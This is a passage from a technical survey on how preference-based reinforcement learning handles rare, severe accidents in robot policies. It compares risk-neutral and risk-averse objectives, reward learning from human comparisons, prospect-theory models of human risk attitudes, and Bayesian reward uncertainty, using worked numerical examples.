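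*Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of objective for short sequences of actions. A program labels the recorded actions as preferred and actions recorded in another scene as rejected, so nobody judges an accident. *SmoothVLA* (2026) also generates its comparisons automatically, while *RoDiF* (2026) trains directly on people's preferences.

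Some recent methods optimise a different objective. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets a person take over when the robot gets into trouble. The program marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and makes them less likely. It uses a formula adapted from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, but applies it to single actions rather than to the spread of outcomes. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asks people to compare runs separately on speed, safety or any other quality they name. The policy learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given its scores on these qualities, and the user then requests high scores.

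The clearest exceptions are Zhao and colleagues' method and the one Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) present in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. Both can maximise CVaR. SafeVLA, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), is a partial exception. It maximises task return while keeping several safety costs within set limits, but it relies on designed safety rules instead of people's comparisons.

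| Method | Described by | What the policy maximises | Weight on a rare accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Lee and colleagues | Expected return, plus a bonus for varied actions | Its probability |
| Contrastive preference learning | Hejna and colleagues | Expected return, plus a bonus for varied actions | Its probability, if people judge decisions and not luck |
| GRAPE | Zhang and colleagues | Expected reward of a run, minus a penalty for departing from the old policy | Its probability, in the stated objective |
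| VISTA | Chen and colleagues | Expected reward of a short action sequence, minus the same penalty | None; the pairs contain no accidents |
| HAPO | Xia and colleagues | Desirability of individual actions | Failures fill a quarter of each training batch |
| Freeform preference learning | Torne and colleagues | Likelihood of recorded actions, given their scores | Depends on the scores requested |
| SafeVLA | *Vision-Language-Action Safety* | Expected task return within cost budgets | Its probability, within a limit |
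| RA-PbRL | Zhao and colleagues | CVaR or a similar measure of the return | More than its probability |
| UA-PbRL | Xu and colleagues | CVaR under a learned distribution of rewards | More than its probability |

The table does not list every method, but it supports the limited claim that the widely copied methods are risk-neutral and the risk-averse ones are recent. Training without preference comparisons shows a similar pattern. *SafeDojo* (2026) observes that methods which train robot models inside a learned simulator optimise task return without explicit safety constraints.

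Xia and colleagues' fixed quota gives failures more weight than their frequency alone would, but it does not account for severity. Requesting high scores, as Torne and colleagues do, could go wrong when outcomes depend partly on luck. In the workshop example, the recorded runs that were both fast and harmless are the clean trips on the short route. A policy that imitated them would take the short route and still collide on 2% of trips. People could prevent this by marking a clean trip as unsafe because the route was risky, but they would have to recognise a danger that caused no harm on that trip.

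### People compare outcomes, not gambles

Each clip that a person compares shows only one of the outcomes that could have occurred. Someone watching the workshop robot can see a clean short trip, a long trip or a collision, but not that the gamble had a 98% chance of a clean trip and a 2% chance of a collision.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that such comparisons can leave the best action undetermined. In their example, a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action has the higher average if the prize is 11, but the safe action does if the prize is 9. In both cases, a person who always picks the better outcome ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so even unlimited comparisons would not reveal which action to take. The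 same problem arises in the workshop, where people would rank a clean short trip first, a long trip second and a collision last for any collision value below 8, but the route with the higher mean changes when that value crosses −90.

Economists distinguish ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, from cardinal utility, which also explains choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive a cardinal utility from those choices. Suppose a person would be equally happy with a long route or a short route with collision rate $p$. If a short trip without a collision is worth 10 and the long trip 8, a collision must be worth $10-2/p$. That is −90 if $p$ is one in fifty, and −19,990 if $p$ is one in ten thousand. People who compare two finished clips do not state what collision rate they would accept.

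Knox and colleagues' proof assumes a person who never makes a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model instead assumes that people answer inconsistently, and more so when the gap between two returns is small, which lets it recover the size of the gap. These inconsistencies seem a poor guide to risk, because their rate measures how hard two clips are to tell apart, not the chance of an accident that a person would accept. A scuffed crate and a broken hand are both easy to tell from a clean trip, so people would pick the clean trip almost every time in either case.

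### Few comparisons pair one accident with another

To learn that a broken hand is much worse than a scuffed crate, a reward model needs comparisons between the two. Random pairs rarely provide them. If 2% of trips end in a collision, 500 random pairs contain on average

$$500\times0.02^2=0.2$$

pairs with a collision on both sides. There is an 82% chance of having none. About 20 pairs set a collision against a clean trip, and the other 480 contain no collision.

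Short clips further reduce the number of comparisons that show a collision. If the program cuts one-minute trips into two-second clips, only one clip in 1,500 shows a collision, and a person who judges 500 random pairs has a 51% chance of never seeing one. Collisions also become rarer as the policy improves. At a collision rate of 0.2%, even 500 pairs of whole trips would include only about two with a collision.

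Choosing pairs more cleverly does not necessarily help. One strategy that Lee and colleagues tested selects pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to fifty-fifty. Two collisions with similar scores would qualify, but so would two clean trips with similar scores, and pairs of clean trips are 2,400 times as common. Christiano and colleagues' method, which selects pairs on which the models in an ensemble disagree, would not help either. If one model scores a collision at −20 and another at −500, both still predict that the person will prefer the clean trip, so the program would detect no disagreement.

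Zhang and colleagues pair the highest-ranked runs with the lowest-ranked ones, so every comparison includes a failure, but none is between two failures. Their cost score would also make severe failures hard to tell apart, because it is the exponential of minus the total cost. A total cost of 5 gives a score of 0.007, and a cost of 50 gives practically zero.

Fixed collections of old runs can have a further imbalance. Xu and colleagues point out that risky policies tend to produce more varied trajectories, so people compare each kind of trajectory less often. Their example is an operator who takes a robot into unfamiliar places. Designers could stage accidents in a simulator and ask people to compare them with each other, but the standard training loop does not include this step.

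### The logistic curve flattens out

The twenty or so comparisons between a collision and a clean trip show that collisions are bad but give almost no indication of how bad, because the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model is nearly flat at large gaps in value. The true collision value in the workshop is −50, which is 60 less than the value of a clean short trip, but the reward model might learn any of the values listed below.

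| Learned value of a collision | Gap below a clean short trip | Predicted chance that a person prefers the collision | Mean, short route | CVaR at level 0.2, short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 149 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 9.8 | 9 |
| −5 | 15 | 1 in 3.3 million | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| −50 | 60 | about 1 in $10^{26}$ | 8.8 | 4 |

Changing the collision's value from −5 to −50 widens the gap from 15 to 60, but the model predicts the person's choice with a probability above 0.9999 at either gap. The change would therefore lower the total loss on twenty correct answers by only about 0.000006, so the training algorithm has practically no gradient to push the value further down. By comparison, a single correct answer between a clean short trip and a long trip contributes 0.13 to the loss.

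If people always reject collisions, no finite score for a collision fits best, because the likelihood keeps rising, by ever smaller amounts, as the score falls. Xu and colleagues note that maximum likelihood can make reward values diverge in this way. In practice, the final score would depend on how long training lasts and how strongly the program discourages large network weights, both of which are unrelated to the harm a collision causes.

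Human error has the opposite effect. Suppose that a person compares twenty collisions with clean short trips and clicks on the wrong clip once. If the reward model gives every collision the same value, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 19$, or 2.9, which puts a collision at 7.1, just below the long route. At that value, even a robot that maximises CVaR at level 0.05 takes the short route, whose CVaR would be 8.8. But this result depends on the assumed error rate. Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. Half of those random answers would be wrong, so the assumption already accounts for one error in twenty, and the same twenty answers make the best-fitting gap infinite and put a collision at minus infinity.

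A chain of closer comparisons could in principle measure a large gap in returns. People choose the better of two clips 95% of the time when the returns differ by about 3, which leaves enough disagreement to estimate the difference. Covering a gap of 60 would take twenty such steps, from a clean trip through increasingly serious mishaps. Most of those steps would compare one mishap with another, and the standard data contain very few such pairs.

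### Averaging what remains

The short route's mean is higher than the long route's mean of 8 for every collision value in the table above, so a risk-neutral robot takes the short route.

Changing only the objective may not be enough. With the true collision value of −50, the short route's CVaR at level 0.2 is 4, and the robot takes the long route. If the reward model has learned −5, the calculation becomes

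$$\frac{0.02\times(-5)+0.18\times10}{0.2}=8.5$$

and the robot takes the short route. The highest level at which a risk-averse robot prefers the long route is proportional to the learned gap: about 0.6 when the gap is 60, and 0.15 when it is 15. A designer could compensate with a stricter level, such as 0.05, but would have to suspect that the reward model had underestimated the harm.

A stricter CVaR level cannot help if the reward model gives a minor accident and a serious one the same score. Suppose one route scuffs a crate on four trips in a hundred, another hits a person on one trip in a hundred, and all other trips return 10. The true values are −5 for scuffing a crate and −500 for hitting a person. Since people always prefer a clean trip to either accident, the reward model might score both at −5. At level 0.05, the route that hits people would have a CVaR of 7, against −2 for the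 route that scuffs crates. With the true values, its CVaR would be −92. The robot chooses the route that hits people at any level above 0.01, and at 0.01 and below the two routes tie. No other risk measure based only on the learned returns would prefer the route that scuffs crates, unless it favoured worse outcomes.

Some methods without a reward model could produce a robot that does worse than a risk-neutral one. Zhang and colleagues derive their loss as though the policy controlled the whole run, when it controls only the robot's actions. Their method scores each run by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the old one. A run that ends in a collision therefore gets the same score as one that doesn't if the robot does exactly the same thing in both.

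In the workshop, this turns learning into a vote. A clean short trip beats a long trip 88% of the time, and a collision practically always loses to one. If people compare random short and long trips, the short route therefore wins

$$0.98\times0.88+0.02\times0\approx86\%$$

of the comparisons. The loss makes the short route more likely, and it would do the same if a collision were a million times worse. Starting from equal preference for the two routes, the policy would favour the short one until the collision rate exceeded 43%, whereas a robot that maximised the true mean return would switch at one in thirty. Real collisions often result from the robot's own movements, and then the actions differ and the method can learn to avoid them. The problem arises when the same actions can end well or badly.

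### A test of risk alignment

*Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz, 2023) examines the standard method experimentally. The paper defines an agent as risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. Under this definition, a robot that is more cautious than its user wishes is also misaligned.

Researchers tested Christiano and colleagues' 2017 agent in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of square cells. From the results and from theory, they conclude that the way the agent asks for comparisons may leave information about risk out of the preference data. They also note that the reinforcement learning algorithm does not explicitly account for risk, so more informative comparisons alone would not make it risk-averse. Because the experiments cover one agent in very simple worlds, they are better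 evidence that the problem exists than of how often it would affect a physical robot.

### Is a large penalty enough?

A robot that maximises its mean return takes the long route if the reward model scores a collision below −90. A reward model trained on comparisons would learn a penalty that large only by chance, because −5 and −500 fit the data almost equally well. A designer could add the penalty by hand, but that requires a reliable way to detect collisions and a person to choose the number, which is the work that preference learning was supposed to avoid.

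Very large penalties also magnify the effect of false alarms. Suppose that the penalty for a collision is 10,000 and that the reward model misclassifies a harmless event as a collision on one in a thousand trips along the long route. The route's average return falls from 8 to about −2, so a robot that could stay in its bay for a return of 0 would never leave.

The standard method can also fail when an accident ends the run early, because the comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward. If the learned reward happens to be −0.5 per step and 200 steps remain, finishing the trip yields −100, so a crash that yields −50 and ends the run is the better choice. Knox and colleagues found that the standard preference model performed catastrophically in gridworlds with runs of varying length unless they corrected for this.

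Work on vision-language-action models also gives reasons for doubt. *VLSA* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty in the reward rather than a hard constraint, so a robot's safety still depends on the model's output. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that soft penalties on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method maximises reward where a learned estimate indicates that the robot can stay safe, and focuses on recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, it reports 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher. These are the developers' own results, and the safety feedback comes from a vision-language model's scores, not people's comparisons. They still suggest that a better-designed constraint can improve both safety and success, which a larger penalty alone would be unlikely to do. A learned safety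 cost can still be too low, for much the same reasons as a learned reward.

### Can the reward already contain the risk aversion?

A more fundamental objection, from expected utility theory, is that maximising an average can produce risk-averse behaviour if the averaged quantity is a concave utility, meaning that equal losses hurt more the worse off a person already is.

Suppose the workshop returns are in euros and the owner's utility for $x$ euros is $-e^{-x/20}$. The average utility is −0.84 on the short route and −0.67 on the long one. A robot that maximises average utility therefore takes the long route, although the short route earns 8.8 euros on average and the long one earns 8. To this owner, the short route is worth the same as a guaranteed 3.5 euros. If the reward model had learned this utility, also using CVaR would count the owner's risk aversion twice.

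The theory is sound here, but it requires the learned reward to be a utility for gambles, which comparisons of finished clips cannot establish by themselves. The owner would rank the three outcomes the same way with or without the exponential, and any difference in how consistently they answered would depend on the assumed error model. So even if a learned reward curves the right way, that is no evidence that it matches the owner's willingness to take risks.

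Adding up rewards also restricts which preferences the method can represent. A hospital might tolerate a ten-minute delay from a delivery robot, but a twenty-minute delay means an operation starts without its supplies, so the second ten minutes are far worse than the first. A reward that depends only on the robot's current state and action cannot express this difference unless the state records how late the robot already is. Torne and colleagues' reward model scores each moment using everything the robot has observed so far, so it could represent such a preference if people's comparisons reflected it.

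### Judging the decision instead of the luck

Information about gambles would enter the comparisons if people judged the robot's decisions instead of their outcomes. Knox and colleagues propose a preference model based on this idea. It replaces the return of a clip with its regret:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected return if the robot acts optimally from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a_t$ and then acts optimally. The probability of preferring one clip to another is a logistic function of the difference in their regret. Because $Q^*$ averages over what might happen next, luck does not affect an action's regret. For example, buying a lottery ticket is an equally bad decision whether or not the ticket wins.

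Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between the sum of rewards and regret with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because no penalty has occurred yet, but the second has lower regret.

If a collision in the workshop is worth −200, the short route averages 5.8, a regret of 2.2 compared with the long route. A person who judges by regret would then prefer a long trip to a clean short one 90% of the time, so the program could learn about the danger without anyone watching a collision. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of such comparisons identifies a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They also point out that these are preferences over lotteries, which can reveal a cardinal utility.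 The concave-utility argument requires this information.

It is much less clear that people would answer this way. To do so, they would have to know the collision rate and ignore how each trip ended. If a collision is worth −50, the short route has the higher mean, and the model predicts that people prefer it 69% of the time, even when the clip shows a collision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or question design can influence which they judge.

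Knox and colleagues tested people's preferences only in a task where every action had a certain result. Crowd workers compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Regret predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards and led to better policies. The experiments with chance events used synthetic preferences, so the results don't show whether regret also predicts people's choices better when outcomes are uncertain. For people who judge observed outcomes, Knox and colleagues suggest a version of regret that includes the effect of luck, but they acknowledge that it has the same weakness as the standard model when actions have uncertain results.

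Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, their method recovers the best policy if people judge by regret. If people judged the workshop trips by outcome instead, the policy would again favour the short route because it wins 86% of the comparisons.

Using regret also assumes that people judge risk by expected return, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are expected returns. Regret can represent a person who dislikes risk because collisions have a very low utility, but not someone who gives rare disasters more weight than their probability, which people often do according to prospect theory.

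## Modelling people's own attitude to risk

A program can find out how much weight a person gives to a rare disaster by asking them to compare actions that each have several possible outcomes. In the workshop, the person would choose between the short route, with its 2% collision rate, and the long one. Their choice depends on how bad they think a collision is and on how they treat a 2% chance. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to learn both from the same comparisons.

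Tung and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry model but apply it to the values, $V$, of two actions instead of the returns of two clips. The simplest choice of $V$ is expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes. They argue that most preference learning assumes people choose by expected utility, and that this assumption misrepresents people's preferences when harms are rare and serious. They instead define $V$ using cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people choose between gambles.

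### How the theory values a gamble

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered the theory as a description of real choices, including many that expected utility theory cannot explain. In their model, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they already have. If $x$ is the distance from that point, its value is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

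The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss of 10 hurts more than twice as much as a gain of 10 pleases. The exponent makes each further unit matter slightly less than the one before, so a loss of 500 counts only 7.6 times as much as a loss of 50.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the probabilities of unlikely outcomes and lower than those of likely ones. It is "cumulative" because it applies the weighting function $w$ to the probability of doing at least as badly as a given loss, or at least as well as a given gain. If the two worst losses have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the worst gets the weight $w(p_1)$ and the next gets $w(p_1+p_2)-w(p_1)$. The original prospect theory of 1979 weighted each outcome separately, so it could favour an action that was never better than another and sometimes worse.

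Tversky and Kahneman estimated the values 0.88 and 2.25 as medians across 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. In this model, people avoid risk when a loss is unlikely but seek it when a loss is likely, and do the reverse for gains. Twenty-two of the students showed the whole pattern.

Tung and colleagues put the students' median parameters into a weighting function from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

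$$w(p)=\exp\big(-(-\ln p)^k\big)$$

If $k$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, as in their list of parameters, a 2% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.077. With a reference point of 0, the short route is then worth

$$0.912\times10^{0.88}-0.077\times2.25\times50^{0.88}\approx1.5$$

and the long route $8^{0.88}\approx6.2$. The person strongly prefers the long route, although the short one has the higher mean. They would switch only if the collision rate fell below about 1 in 1,800, whereas a robot that maximises CVaR at level 0.05 would switch at 1 in 600.

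These figures depend on a questionable combination, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted 0.61 and 0.69 to a different function:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^k}{\big(p^k+(1-p)^k\big)^{1/k}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman's function gives a 2% loss a weight of 0.062 and makes the short route worth 2.2. The person still takes the long route, but would now switch to the short one if the collision rate fell to about 1 in 425. Prelec illustrates his own function with $k=0.65$, which gives a 2% chance a weight of 0.088, so the weights in Tung and colleagues' version are plausible even though nobody measured them. Neither switching rate deserves much trust. Tversky and Kahneman say their function fits reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but warn that people may either greatly overweight or ignore very small probabilities, and a working robot's accident rate should be very small.

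The reference point also matters, and Tversky and Kahneman note that no formal theory explains how people choose it. Someone used to clean short trips might regard a return of 10 as normal and therefore see the long route as a sure loss of 2.

| Reference point | Long route | Short route, 2% collisions | Short route, 0.1% collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | −4.1 | −6.4 | −1.9 |

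At a collision rate of 2%, the person chooses the long route with either reference point. At 0.1%, they choose the long route if their reference point is 0 and the short one if it is 10. The wording of a question could therefore change the person's answer even when the routes and the person's knowledge of them stay the same.

### Mistaking caution for a larger penalty

A program that assumes expected utility has to attribute all of a person's caution to how bad the outcomes are. Suppose the program is given values of 10 for a short trip without a collision and 8 for a long trip, and the person follows prospect theory with Tung and colleagues' parameters and a reference point of 0. This person is indifferent between the routes when the short one has a collision rate of 1 in 1,800, so the program would estimate the value of a collision at about −3,600.

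If the program asks instead about an even chance of a clean trip or a collision, the same person finds the gamble as bad as a sure return of −18. The program would now infer a collision value of about −46, although the true value is −50 in both cases. No single collision value fits both answers, so the learned penalty depends on the odds in the questions, and a robot that later met different odds would be far too cautious or not cautious enough.

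Tung and colleagues tested whether modelling the weights avoids this error. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces, and picks one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the program simulates 50 runs and summarises each one by how close the robot came to a pedestrian, how far it made people deviate, how much progress it made, how smooth its path was and how often it collided.

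Scripted teachers, not people, compared the actions. Each teacher followed expected utility, prospect theory with the students' median parameters, or prospect theory with more loss aversion and more distorted probabilities. One learner assumed expected utility, with utility as a weighted sum of the five features. The other estimated those weights together with the parameters of prospect theory.

Over five random seeds, the learner whose assumption matched the teacher did better. When the teacher followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner had lower regret on new scenes, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters only made learning less efficient. When the teacher followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. Tung and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and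 leave tests with people to future work.

The matching learner's win is unsurprising. The experiment does show that the extra parameters can be learned from comparisons in a modest problem, which was not obvious. But it measures regret by the teacher's own valuation, so a robot that reproduces the teacher's overweighting of rare events scores well by definition, and the experiment can't show whether that robot would be safer.

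Fifty rollouts are also too few to estimate the probability of rare accidents. Each rollout counts for one-fiftieth of the distribution, so the estimated probability of a collision is either zero or at least 2%. If an action causes a collision once in a thousand runs, 95% of batches contain no collisions and the action looks safe. In the other 5%, the estimated probability is at least 2%, so the collision gets a weight of at least 0.077, over three times the 0.022 that its true probability would get.

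A designer could also specify the person's attitude to risk in advance. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for training policies to maximise a prospect-theory value, but the method needs the utility and weighting functions as inputs. The paper suggests using prospect theory to design an initial reward and then refining it with human feedback. This would reduce the number of comparisons needed if the standard parameters suited the user, but the available human data give some reason to doubt that they would.

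### What drivers and cup stackers did

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, fitted cumulative prospect theory to people's choices so that a robot could predict what its human partner would do. In a survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would be fined $500 for running a red light, but if they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people chose to stop. Most stopped whether the survey stated the odds, reported that 19 of 380 earlier cars had met a red light, or gave no figure, and whether or not they had an eight-second time limit.

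The prospect-theory model matched these choices much better than a "noisily rational" model, in which people usually pick the action with the higher expected reward. The two models did equally well at a 95% chance of red, where stopping also had the higher expected reward.

Kwon and colleagues then had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, and an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but fell four times in five. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten participants built it in 75% of trials. When the robot predicted this choice, it reached for cups its partner did not want, and the pair built towers faster while the arm moved less. When it predicted that people would maximise their average points, it often got in their way.

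The unstable tower averages 21 points, so the people who chose the stable one gave up one point on average. In the driving survey, when one option was much better on average, people chose it in 93% of trials. These results show risk aversion when the options are nearly equal on average, but they are weaker evidence that people would accept a large loss of speed to avoid a small danger.

The cup task also shows that parameters borrowed from another study can predict the wrong choice. With a reference point of 0, Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters overweight the 20% chance of winning and value the unstable tower at 15.7 and the stable one at 14.0, so they predict that people will choose the unstable tower. If participants regarded the sure 20 points as already theirs, the prediction would reverse. Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the parameters to their own participants'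 choices. Fitting them to one individual would take more care, because Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion across types of gamble. They also found that a student's valuations of the same gamble in successive sessions had a correlation of only 0.55.

### Inferring attitudes from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's costs from how they act instead of from which clips they prefer. Most versions assume that the person minimises average cost. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017) and tested their method with ten people in a simulated driving game. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extended the method in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) and tested it with ten people in a more realistic simulator.

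Both versions assume that the driver uses a coherent risk measure, meaning one that satisfies the first four of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms. Any such measure can be proved to equal the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. The set contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral driver, and every distribution for a driver who plans for the worst case. The program therefore searches for the set that best explains the driver's actions while also learning the costs.

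Participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car began one of four manoeuvres at random. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide data for training the model and another to provide data for testing it.

The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back. According to the model, this driver behaved as if the leader would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. Another driver almost disregarded braking but was very unsure how often the leader would accelerate. A third followed at about three car lengths and showed no clear distortion. For the most cautious driver, the new model's errors in predicting the distance between the cars were 22% lower than a risk-neutral model's. For the third driver, they were only 2.6% lower.

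Singh and colleagues also ask whether adjusting the costs alone could have produced these gains. For the most cautious driver, they describe the costs learned with and without the risk measure as extremely similar, and conclude that the risk measure made the difference. Three of the four main weights are close, but the weight on getting too near the leader roughly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.092, so some of the improvement may have come from the costs.

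A minute of driving is very little data, and the inference can go wrong. In the earlier experiment, the risk-sensitive model predicted eight of the ten drivers' following distances more accurately than the risk-neutral model did, but it doubled the error for one driver because the inferred set included nearly every possible distribution. Other methods model the person differently. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, infers a value function based on prospect theory.

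### Should the robot copy the person?

Some researchers want an agent to adopt its user's attitude to risk. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses prospect theory to represent people's preferences and aims for outcomes that match them as closely as possible. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021), Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues train an agent on a prospect-theory cost so that it closely mimics a human user. Under Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz's definition of risk alignment, an agent fails if its attitude to risk differs from its user's.

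There is a good argument for adopting the user's attitude to risk when the user bears the consequences. A passenger who dreads a crash suffers on every trip, including the safe ones, so giving a crash more weight than its probability may reflect real harm. Extra weight can also be sensible when the odds are uncertain. Singh and colleagues never told their drivers how often the leader would brake, and someone with a minute's experience has good reason to allow for more braking than they have seen.

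The case for correcting people is stronger for other parts of the theory. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that people find a sure loss of $100 as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. Someone with that attitude would accept a 60% chance of losing $200 to avoid the sure loss, even though the gamble costs $120 on average. A delivery robot that copied them would take bad gambles when it was running late. Copying people would also make the robot undervalue improvements in safety. With Prelec's function and $k=0.69$, cutting an accident rate from two in a million to one in a million halves the accidents but lowers their weight by only 19%.

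It matters whether people overweight a rare harm because they mind it or because they misjudge its probability. A mistake about probability should shrink when people see the correct odds and gain experience. In Kwon and colleagues' survey, most people still braked at the light when told the odds, and the laboratory participants usually built the stable tower despite ten practice trials and encouragement to maximise their points. These choices suggest a preference rather than a mistake, but the laboratory participants gave up only one point by choosing the stable tower, and nobody risked an injury.

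Copying an owner's attitude to risk seems reasonable if the owner understands the odds and will bear the harm. It is much harder to justify when the robot might hit someone else, because the person answering the comparisons has no authority to accept that risk for them. The robot should still account for one-in-a-million accidents even if its owner ignores them, as Tversky and Kahneman say people sometimes do.

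### Keeping the person's attitude apart from the robot's objective

A robot can model a person's attitude to risk without adopting it. Kwon and colleagues stress that their method differs from making a robot always act cautiously. If an autonomous car at a junction predicts that an oncoming driver will risk driving through a yellow light, it should wait.

Preference learning allows the same division. The program can use prospect theory to interpret people's answers, keep the estimated value of a collision, and then train the policy with CVaR or a safety limit that the designer has chosen openly. Without this division, the program could count the person's caution twice, as it would if it had already learned a collision value of −3,600 and then applied CVaR.

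Choices alone do not always make this separation possible. If a collision is the only loss in the workshop, a person with loss aversion of 2.25 who values it at −50 makes the same choices as a person without loss aversion who values it at −126. Tung and colleagues' learner has more evidence for separating the two, because the same five features determine both gains and losses. In the workshop, the designer would have to decide whether loss aversion is a bias to remove or part of how bad a collision is. That decision would change the route of a robot that maximises the mean, but not the route of one that maximises CVaR at level 0.05, because only the first robot has a switching point, −90, between the two values.

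## Caution when the learned reward may be wrong

A robot that trains on a single reward model acts as though that model were correct. In the workshop, people's choices fit collision values of −5, −50 and −500 almost equally well, but the standard program keeps only one of these values. A more cautious program keeps many candidate rewards, gives each a probability, and looks for a policy that performs acceptably under nearly all of them.

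### Keeping many candidate rewards

The Bayesian way to do this starts from a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before anyone has answered a question. The program multiplies the prior by the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded choices $\mathcal D$:

$$P(r\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)\in\mathcal D}\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2\mid r)$$

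The result, called the posterior, is rarely simple enough to write down, so programs draw samples from it. A common method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from any reward and keeps proposing small random changes. The program accepts every change that makes the reward more probable. It accepts other changes only sometimes, and less often the more they lower the reward's probability. After enough steps, it has visited each kind of reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

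Sampling candidate rewards used to be slow because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically has to solve a planning problem repeatedly. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, a method that avoids this planning. It first learns a short list of features from recorded runs, then treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. A run's return is the same weighted sum of its feature totals, so the program can compute the totals once and test each new set of weights with a little arithmetic. For Atari games, it drew 100,000 candidate rewards in five minutes on a laptop.

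An ensemble of reward models is a rougher substitute, in which disagreement between the models indicates uncertainty. A single network can also predict a mean and a spread for each reward instead of one number.

### The mat

Suppose a household robot reaches a mat that it has never crossed. Under rewards with a total probability of 0.9, crossing is a harmless shortcut that returns 10. Under the remaining rewards, the owner would hate to have the mat dirtied, and crossing returns −40. Going round the mat returns 4 in either case. The average return from crossing is

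$$0.9\times10+0.1\times(-40)=5$$

so a robot that maximises the average crosses. The worst fifth of the probability consists of the 0.1 on −40 and another 0.1 on 10, so the CVaR of crossing at level 0.2 is −15, and a robot that maximises CVaR goes round.

This is reward uncertainty, so if crossing is bad, it is bad every time, and a hundred crossings would not average out as a hundred gambles might. But asking the owner one question would remove the uncertainty. A robot that asked first would cross only if the owner did not mind, and would average $0.9\times10+0.1\times4=9.4$.

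Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL for cases in which the robot has to act without asking. They object to planning for the worst candidate reward, which could make a robot avoid a new patch of red flooring in case it is lava. They also object to trusting the average when a self-driving car meets an unfamiliar object in the road. BROIL maximises a blend:

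$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_R\big(v(\pi,R)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(v(\pi,R)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the uncertain reward, $v(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At level 0.2, crossing the mat scores $5\lambda-15(1-\lambda)=20\lambda-15$, which exceeds the score of 4 for going round only when $\lambda$ is above 0.95. The robot therefore goes round unless the designer puts almost all the weight on the mean.

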